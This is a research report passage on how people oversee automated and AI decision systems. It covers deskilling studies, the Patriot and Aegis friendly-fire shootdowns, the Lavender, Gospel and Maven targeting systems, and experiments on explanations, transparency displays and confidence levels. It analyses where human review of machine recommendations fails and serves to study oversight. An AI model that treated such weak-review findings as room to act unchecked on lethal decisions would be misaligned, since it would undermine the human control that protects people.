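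Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for an air operations centre than for a hospital, because an officer has to catch the software's mistakes while she is still relying on it.

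A third study also found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years after AI arrived. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas became better at finding them without AI, while weaker ones stayed the same. The research team included developers of the system, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, since every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

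In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems about right, since two later studies found no loss.

### Programmers learning something new

A randomised trial can better isolate the effect of AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. All of them completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

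*AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026) reports that the group using AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though many accounts mistakenly call this "17% lower". The AI group finished slightly sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

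The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. These questions are the closest these studies come to measuring evaluative skill, and the result suggests that people who let a machine do the work may be least prepared to catch its mistakes. One reason may be that the AI users made fewer mistakes of their own. The Decoder reports that people without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand it.

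Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

The trial shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. It covered a single short session, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. It also doesn't show how AI affects skills people already have.

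Other experiments found that the design of the assistant can change the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. A chatbot tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but the students who used it scored 17% lower than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In another trial Fan describes, people who had used an assistant did better on a later test without it. Decision-support systems resemble the tutor that gave solutions, because a commander with a minute to decide wants a plan rather than a hint.

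### Learning from better machines

Some experts have improved by studying machines that play far better than they do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after programs surpassed them. They also tried more new moves, which tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

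In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that the program AlphaZero used but human games lacked. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players is a very small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn some ideas from a machine that outperforms them, even when its developers can't fully explain how it works.

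Conditions in these games favour learning. Professionals study with the program but play tournaments without it, so they keep practising the skill. They can go over a game for hours afterwards, and they always know who won. The officer has few of these advantages, but a force could reproduce some of them in training by having officers write a plan first and then compare it with the software's. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The officer could write two of her 20 weekly plans by hand in about 40 minutes, preferably on exercise problems, where a worse plan harms nobody.

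People who learn to play more like a Go program do not necessarily learn to catch its mistakes. Professionals had studied strong programs for years before another program exposed KataGo's weakness in handling rings of stones. An officer who learns to plan from software may also come to make similar mistakes, which would make her second opinion less useful.

### What is known about officers

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people can lose moral skills in the same way as technical ones. She holds that good moral judgement comes from repeated practice in real situations, which soldiers lose if autonomous systems take over the decisions. If software weighs the expected civilian deaths against a target's value and an officer only approves the strike, she gets little practice at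 that weighing and may be less able to notice when the software does it badly.

The same reasoning applies to a government's decision to go to war. Leaders make this decision too rarely to get much practice, so they depend on advisers who have spent years assessing threats and options. If software takes over that work, the next generation of advisers may not learn to challenge its assessments.

Vallor's argument is plausible but hard to test. Nobody can mark a judgement of proportionality right or wrong, so a decline in moral skill could go unnoticed or be impossible to prove. Practice in war doesn't always improve moral judgement, since exhaustion, fear and anger can damage it. Vallor also allows that technology could strengthen moral skills. Software might do this by making an officer state what risk to civilians she considers acceptable before it shows her its own answer.

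No published study appears to have followed officers over time to see whether working with AI changes their ability to plan or judge plans, and no staff college appears to have released such data in 2025 or 2026. The experiments with West Point cadets and Australian trainees tested each person on one occasion. The record of how Patriot crews trained is relevant but comes mainly from accident inquiries.

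The argument that relying on machines weakens military operators' skills therefore rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on evidence from other professions. That evidence is strongest for people failing to acquire skills, weaker for people losing skills they had, and almost absent for the skill of evaluating work, measured separately. A force could start to fill the gap by testing officers on writing plans and on finding faults in the software's plans, then retesting them each year alongside a unit that receives the software later. The first test has to take place before the officers' own unit receives the software, because their original skill can't be measured afterwards.

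## What happened in air defence and AI-assisted targeting

Accident inquiries are the best evidence available on how military crews supervise weapons that can choose their own targets. Most of them concern air defence, where the US Army and Navy have had systems able to fire without a human decision since the 1980s. Investigators had recorded data, wreckage and witnesses, and usually established what the crew knew at the time. But the inquiries cover only failures, because no one opens an inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false alarm.

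### The Tornado

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few objects would have been friendly. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft from both sides fly.

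When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to intercept ballistic missiles too fast for people to take part in each step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army came away trusting the automatic mode.

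In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot crew came to fire on the Tornado. Patriot classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic query called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards base. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to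 fire. They saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

The crew had almost no independent way to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they couldn't see the wider air picture. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

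The crew might have avoided the mistake by waiting, even without recognising it. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little of their training on false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

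Accounts differ on whether a person fired. Breaking Defense describes the battery as in automatic mode. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile, and the Pentagon article *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion. The official findings deserve more weight, so the crew probably fired after accepting a wrong identification.

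### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Less than two weeks later, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the missile, and the plane's pilot, Lieutenant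 Nathan White, was killed.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, gives a different account, in which the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation also attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries.

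The two versions suggest different remedies. If the operator approved a recommendation he had the information to question, he should have checked it. If Hawley is right, the tactical director had a working control but didn't know that making a launcher ready would fire it, so doubting the track alone would not have helped him. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use for effective oversight, he had causal power but lacked epistemic access to the effect of his order.

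In either version, the human control that the Army added after the first accident failed to prevent the second. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and the board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

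Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or one for roughly every 20,000 sorties. But it fired in only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against something other than an enemy missile. Its overall accuracy was therefore much higher than its accuracy on the recommendations under review. The board estimated that 60 batteries watching 41,000 flights could have produced millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two accidents.

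These figures make a weaker case for human review than they seem to, because wrongly vetoing a shot could be worse than wrongly firing one. If the two errors were equally bad and nine of every 11 recommendations to fire were right, a reviewer who caught half of the wrong ones could veto up to 11% of the right ones before she did more harm than good. But the coalition feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and one wrongly vetoed shot could have killed far more people than the two accidents did.

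The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also found faults that no reviewer at a screen could have fixed. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly repaired it. Air-defence systems shared far less information than commanders tended to assume.

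### An automated system in all but name

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The person at the controls has the authority to intervene but can't do so usefully. Hawley complains that developers and users thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the official requirement for "positive human control".

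He argues that the Army made this likely. After the 1991 war, it reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. Training emphasised rote drills and getting people qualified to join a crew, so operators' skills were as brittle as the software's rules. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

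His account is a reconstruction by an expert whose advice the Army had ignored, and no better-trained crews faced the same tracks for comparison. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked the information that training would have taught them to use. *Machine Failing* places more of the blame on software development. Contractors built the system to a fixed specification and tested it with operators only near the end, when changing the design was too expensive. Both explanations can be true, since a poorly designed system demands more from its crew.

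Hawley doubts that training is a complete answer. He is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for the job of watching a nearly autonomous system, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Army now has trainees practise on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when the tests departed from the script.

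The Army also restricted the automatic mode. According to Brookings, a later manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. They can still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. Because the rule depends on how Patriot classifies a target, it would not have guaranteed a manual decision in either of the 2003 shootdowns. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it was firing at a supposed ballistic missile when it hit the F/A-18.

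After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Patriot batteries did not fire again in that war and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

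### The Vincennes

The USS Vincennes is the usual example of the opposite error, in which the crew made a mistake although its machine was correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can fire automatically.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The aircraft was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, possibly to attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired when it was nine miles away.

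*Machine Failing* also reports that Fogarty found the Aegis data accurate. Kahn and colleagues go further in their 2024 study of automation bias, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew didn't seem to recognise this. The other accounts of the inquiry support the narrower claim that the system supplied correct data and the crew drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The display gave accurate altitudes but didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the system who had used its forerunners in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator. Some crew members may have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the airliner approached.

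Another possibility is that they read the correct altitude of the wrong aircraft. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another ship, the USS Sides, and then assigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked for the old number would have got figures for an aircraft that really was descending. *Machine Failing* attributes this reconstruction to Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway and doesn't treat it as settled.

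The Navy and Congress gave more weight to psychology. They thought the crew had expected an Iranian attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. Only about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

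Nothing in these accounts suggests that the crew saw Aegis show a climbing aircraft and disbelieved it, although Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of bias against automation. The crew apparently thought they were reporting what the system showed. If so, telling them to trust Aegis more would not have helped, but an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have.

The first official statements about the shootdown were also wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Pentagon approved his findings that August and ordered an administrative censure withdrawn,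 according to the covering memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

### How the Army and Navy run similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things, but the services chose to use them differently. With either system, people can identify tracks themselves or let the system do it, and can order each shot or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

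The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy expected people to make more of the decisions with Aegis. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an air track, even when the system is in an automatic mode. Commanders can turn on automatic functions separately, such as identification friend or foe (IFF) queries in a single area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty.

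The same manual also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get a correct IFF response. A crew that distrusted its equipment, as the Navy had taught it to, could therefore still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

In a November 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach prevents all accidents. The following month, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea.

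The jet was approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman to land, hours after the carrier's strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The Houthis had responded by firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from USS Gettysburg passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025.

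The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the airborne early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems. As a result, the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the crew believed they were cruise missiles.

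In this case people made the error themselves, rather than failing to correct one made by the machine. The machine had accurately labelled the contact "unknown", and they wrongly judged it hostile. The label didn't show that the equipment for recognising friends had failed. A sailor who knew about the failure would have had much less reason to treat an unidentified contact as hostile.

People elsewhere had better information than the Gettysburg's crew. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the Gettysburg had reported a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order. The War Zone adds that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. A lawyer is presumably a much weaker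 judge of radar tracks than an air-defence crew, but this one had a better picture. The strike group had no reliable way to turn the lawyer's observation into a decision.

The investigators held the captain responsible. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The case partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a technical failure. But the investigators judged that the captain could have understood the equipment faults and allowed for them.

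| Accident | What the system showed | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Accurate data on a climbing aircraft | Reported that it was descending, and fired | 290 |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | An incoming anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification and fired | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | Made launchers ready, or approved the launch (accounts differ) | 1 |
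| US Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | An unknown contact | Judged it to be a cruise missile, and fired | 0 |

The table lists two accidents for each service, but the equal counts don't show that the services are equally safe, because the systems had different missions and faced different threats, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each one tracked without incident. The comparison does show that moving decisions from the machine to people changes how accidents happen. The Army's crews relied on a false classification, while the Navy's misread correct data or filled a gap in it.

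None of these accidents is a clean test of how people oversee a machine more competent than they are, either. Patriot could intercept ballistic missiles as no human crew could, but most of its advantage was speed. With more time and a working link to headquarters, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might well have identified it better than the computer did.

### Errors that operators stopped

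Accidents show only the errors that people missed. Nobody can work out how good the reviewers were without also knowing how many errors they stopped.

The public record doesn't show how many false tracks called for a Patriot launch in 2003, so the share that operators caught is unknown. They missed two. If there were only two, they caught none, and if there were 20, they caught 90%. Operators probably stopped at least some, because *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough to make pilots afraid of flying near them. One F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. But a lock isn't a decision to fire, so these reports don't establish how many false tracks called for a launch.

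The inquiries also do not show how many errors people would have made without the machine. Crews identifying aircraft by hand shoot down friendly ones too, and they would presumably have missed some of the nine ballistic missiles. A fair assessment of Patriot would compare its two accidents with the accidents and missed missiles of a less automated system facing the same 41,000 flights, but no such system existed.

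The services could recover part of this from their own data. Patriot and Aegis record what they track, and reviewers could use the recordings to count the false classifications that operators rejected. That would give a catch rate, *h* in the override condition, from real operations.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The public evidence on AI-assisted targeting is weaker than the evidence on air defence. Much of it comes from unnamed officers speaking to journalists and from armed forces describing their own systems. In 1988, Pentagon officials got the direction of an airliner wrong even though they had access to the ship's data, so early claims about targeting software deserve caution whichever side makes them.

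The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazines +972 and Local Call described in April 2024. Their account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that an internal check of several hundred cases had found the system correct about 90% of the time.

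The Israeli military disputes these press claims. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require careful review and some of its units may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Timed logs of the reviews would help settle this, but neither side has published any.

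If the officers' figures are right and 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would almost never reject a correct recommendation, so it easily meets the override condition. The check would improve on the machine by removing the women listed by mistake, but it would provide very little protection because every man listed by mistake would stay on the list.

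The 90% figure also depends on what counts as a militant. Someone had to decide, for instance, whether to include a police officer or an aid worker with ties to Hamas. A looser definition would make the system look more accurate without changing any of its recommendations.

The Gospel, another Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Part of the evidence about it is official, because the Israeli military described the system on its own website in 2023. It said the Gospel produces recommendations for an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person.

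Complete agreement between analysts and the machine is a strange goal for a human check. A high rate of agreement is good evidence that both are right if the analysts reach their conclusions independently. But if they see the machine's recommendation first and their superiors expect them to match it, agreement may only mean that they have stopped objecting.

The volume of targets adds to the pressure. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day in an earlier conflict. Kochavi had championed the system, but if his figures are roughly right, the military had to either use many more analysts or spend much less time on each target.

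### Maven

The US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which merges sensor feeds, helps staff find targets and pairs them with weapons. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed ways to use it through a series of exercises. In a 2024 study for CSET, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would allow 72 seconds for each decision if 20 people shared them equally.

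These figures describe speed and staffing. On accuracy, officials told Bloomberg in February 2024 that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. These are service claims reported by the press, and the software has had more than two years to improve. At the time, people were better than Maven at this task, and Maven's advantage was that it could search far more images than they could.

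Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis suggests that people who recognise tanks better than the software does can usefully check it. It is less certain that they can do so at 72 seconds per decision, and exercises that report only speed can't show whether they can.

US forces later used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, during which a strike hit a school in the city of Minab. No public evidence shows that Maven nominated the school as a target, though some commentary has treated the strike as an AI failure. To attribute the strike to the software, an investigator would need to know how the site got on to the target list, how old the information about it was, and what the people who approved the strike saw. Without those facts, this terrible targeting error can't be counted as evidence about how well people supervise a machine.

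Mistakes caught before anyone fires seldom become public. In September 2026, CNN reported a possible exception involving false AI-generated intelligence about a Chinese ship. One press account of a single case can't show how often analysts have rejected or believed similar false intelligence.

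## Whether teaming methods help people check a better machine

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol on the screen and had about a minute to decide, with almost no way to check it. Teaming research offers several ways to help people in such situations, including explanations, confidence levels and rules about who does what. Each assumes that the person has a particular ability, such as recognising a bad reason. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that research on decision support mainly explains how people come to trust a system, and offers less on how to judge whether a specific recommendation deserves that trust.

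### Explanations of bad advice

An explanation shows some of the reasons behind a recommendation, so that a person can reject the recommendation if the reasons are poor. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of this idea with 457 hospital clinicians, who used X-rays, case details and help from AI models to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. Some models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

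Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not reverse this, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians presumably know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so they could have rejected the advice, but they apparently didn't connect this knowledge with a coloured patch on an X-ray. An officer looking at a similar map of a target image would have to make the same connection in less time.

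Explanations in words may be even more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found in a clinical decision-support experiment that they led people to rely too much on the AI. Even correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. An AI strike planner that chose the wrong weapon for a target could similarly mislead its operator by explaining, truthfully, that its route avoids a known radar and saves fuel.

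Officers' requests for explanations are weak evidence that explanations would help them catch errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% thought it important that AI explain its diagnoses. But across the explanation methods they tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### When checking is easier than solving

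Explanations have reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

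In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following the list was hard work too. In one version the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

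A person doesn't have to be good at mazes to see that a route goes through a wall, so this kind of explanation can still help when the machine is more competent than the person checking it. Parts of a strike plan can be checked in the same way. If the screen showed the fuel each aircraft needs beside the fuel it carries, the officer could spot a shortfall in seconds. But nothing on the screen can show her as plainly that an enemy battery will move before the aircraft arrive. And software that can colour a route blue where it crosses a wall could also reject the route, in which case nobody would need to review that error.

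The mazes were also a favourable test because the highlighted route always revealed the mistake, whereas real explanations may hide it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that generated text was accurate, though neither makes the text easier to check.

### Displays for uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers often use "transparency" for displays that show how a system reached its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* outlines a common model with three levels. The first covers the system's goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are.

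Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested displays they had designed from this model in consultation with Australian Defence. On each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed or miscalculated the effect of something on the route, such as rain. A fuller display showed which factors the software had counted and the scores it had calculated, so a careful reader could find the mistake.

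With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the right recommendations, up from 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, up from 72%. They also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. The display made them better overall at telling good advice from bad, but almost all of the improvement came from accepting good advice. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes other experiments with more encouraging results, in which people with more transparent systems accepted more correct proposals and also rejected more wrong ones.

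Targeting software often combines readings from several sensors into a single answer, and a designer might want to show what each sensor indicated. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a civilian equivalent, in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one based on its specifications.

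The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the separate verdicts agreed or not. People were still more willing to accept the advice when they saw agreement, but seeing disagreement did not affect their decisions. In every version of the experiment, people with the AI scored between 62% and 67%, well below the AI alone. Agreement between real sensors is probably evidence that they are right, provided that they fail for different reasons. But a camera and a heat sensor will also agree that a decoy is a tank if it looks like one and is as warm as one.

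The override condition gives a way to compare these displays. A reviewer who catches a share *h* of wrong recommendations and rejects a share *f* of right ones does better than the machine alone only if the machine's accuracy is below *h*/(*h* + *f*).

| Task and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Machine accuracy above which review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicles, basic display | 86% | 72% | 84% |
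| Uncrewed vehicles, fuller display | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Car prices, overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 58% |
| Car prices, separate verdicts too | 74.7% | 35.8% | 59% |

The fuller vehicle display is an improvement by this measure, because false overrides cause most of the errors when the machine is good. But reviewers who accepted and rejected plans at the rates in the second row would still lower the score of the best planning tool in the Air Force's third sprint, from 97% valid plans to about 90%.

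People's rates would probably change with a better machine, but they might not improve. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable version but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because they no longer looked closely. Withholding the recommendation might make them look. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, people did seem to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when they had one.

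### How sure the machine is

A confidence level is meant to help people choose which of the software's recommendations to check. An officer would then need to plan better than the software only on plans with low confidence levels.

Half of the students in the vehicle experiment saw how confident the software was in its recommendation for each mission. "Highly confident" recommendations were right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60%. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice labeled "somewhat confident" and 64% of the wrong advice labeled "highly confident", but they also rejected more of the right advice when it had the lower label. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

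The students' reviews improved accuracy a lot when the software was less confident and reduced it slightly when the software was highly confident. Based on the published rates, students were right on about 82% of the less confident recommendations, where the software alone would have scored 60%. On the highly confident ones, they were right about 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the software.

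Pilots have overreacted when a system reported low confidence in its advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice on in-flight icing, with a display of the system's updated confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which was a mistake when the advice was right. If there are only two options, advice that is 60% likely to be right is better than its opposite.

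All of this depends on the AI's confidence levels being accurate, and people are poor at noticing when they aren't. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people working with an overconfident AI recognised this. The rate of misuse, or relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, was 41% among people working with the overconfident AI and 28% among those who saw accurate confidence levels.

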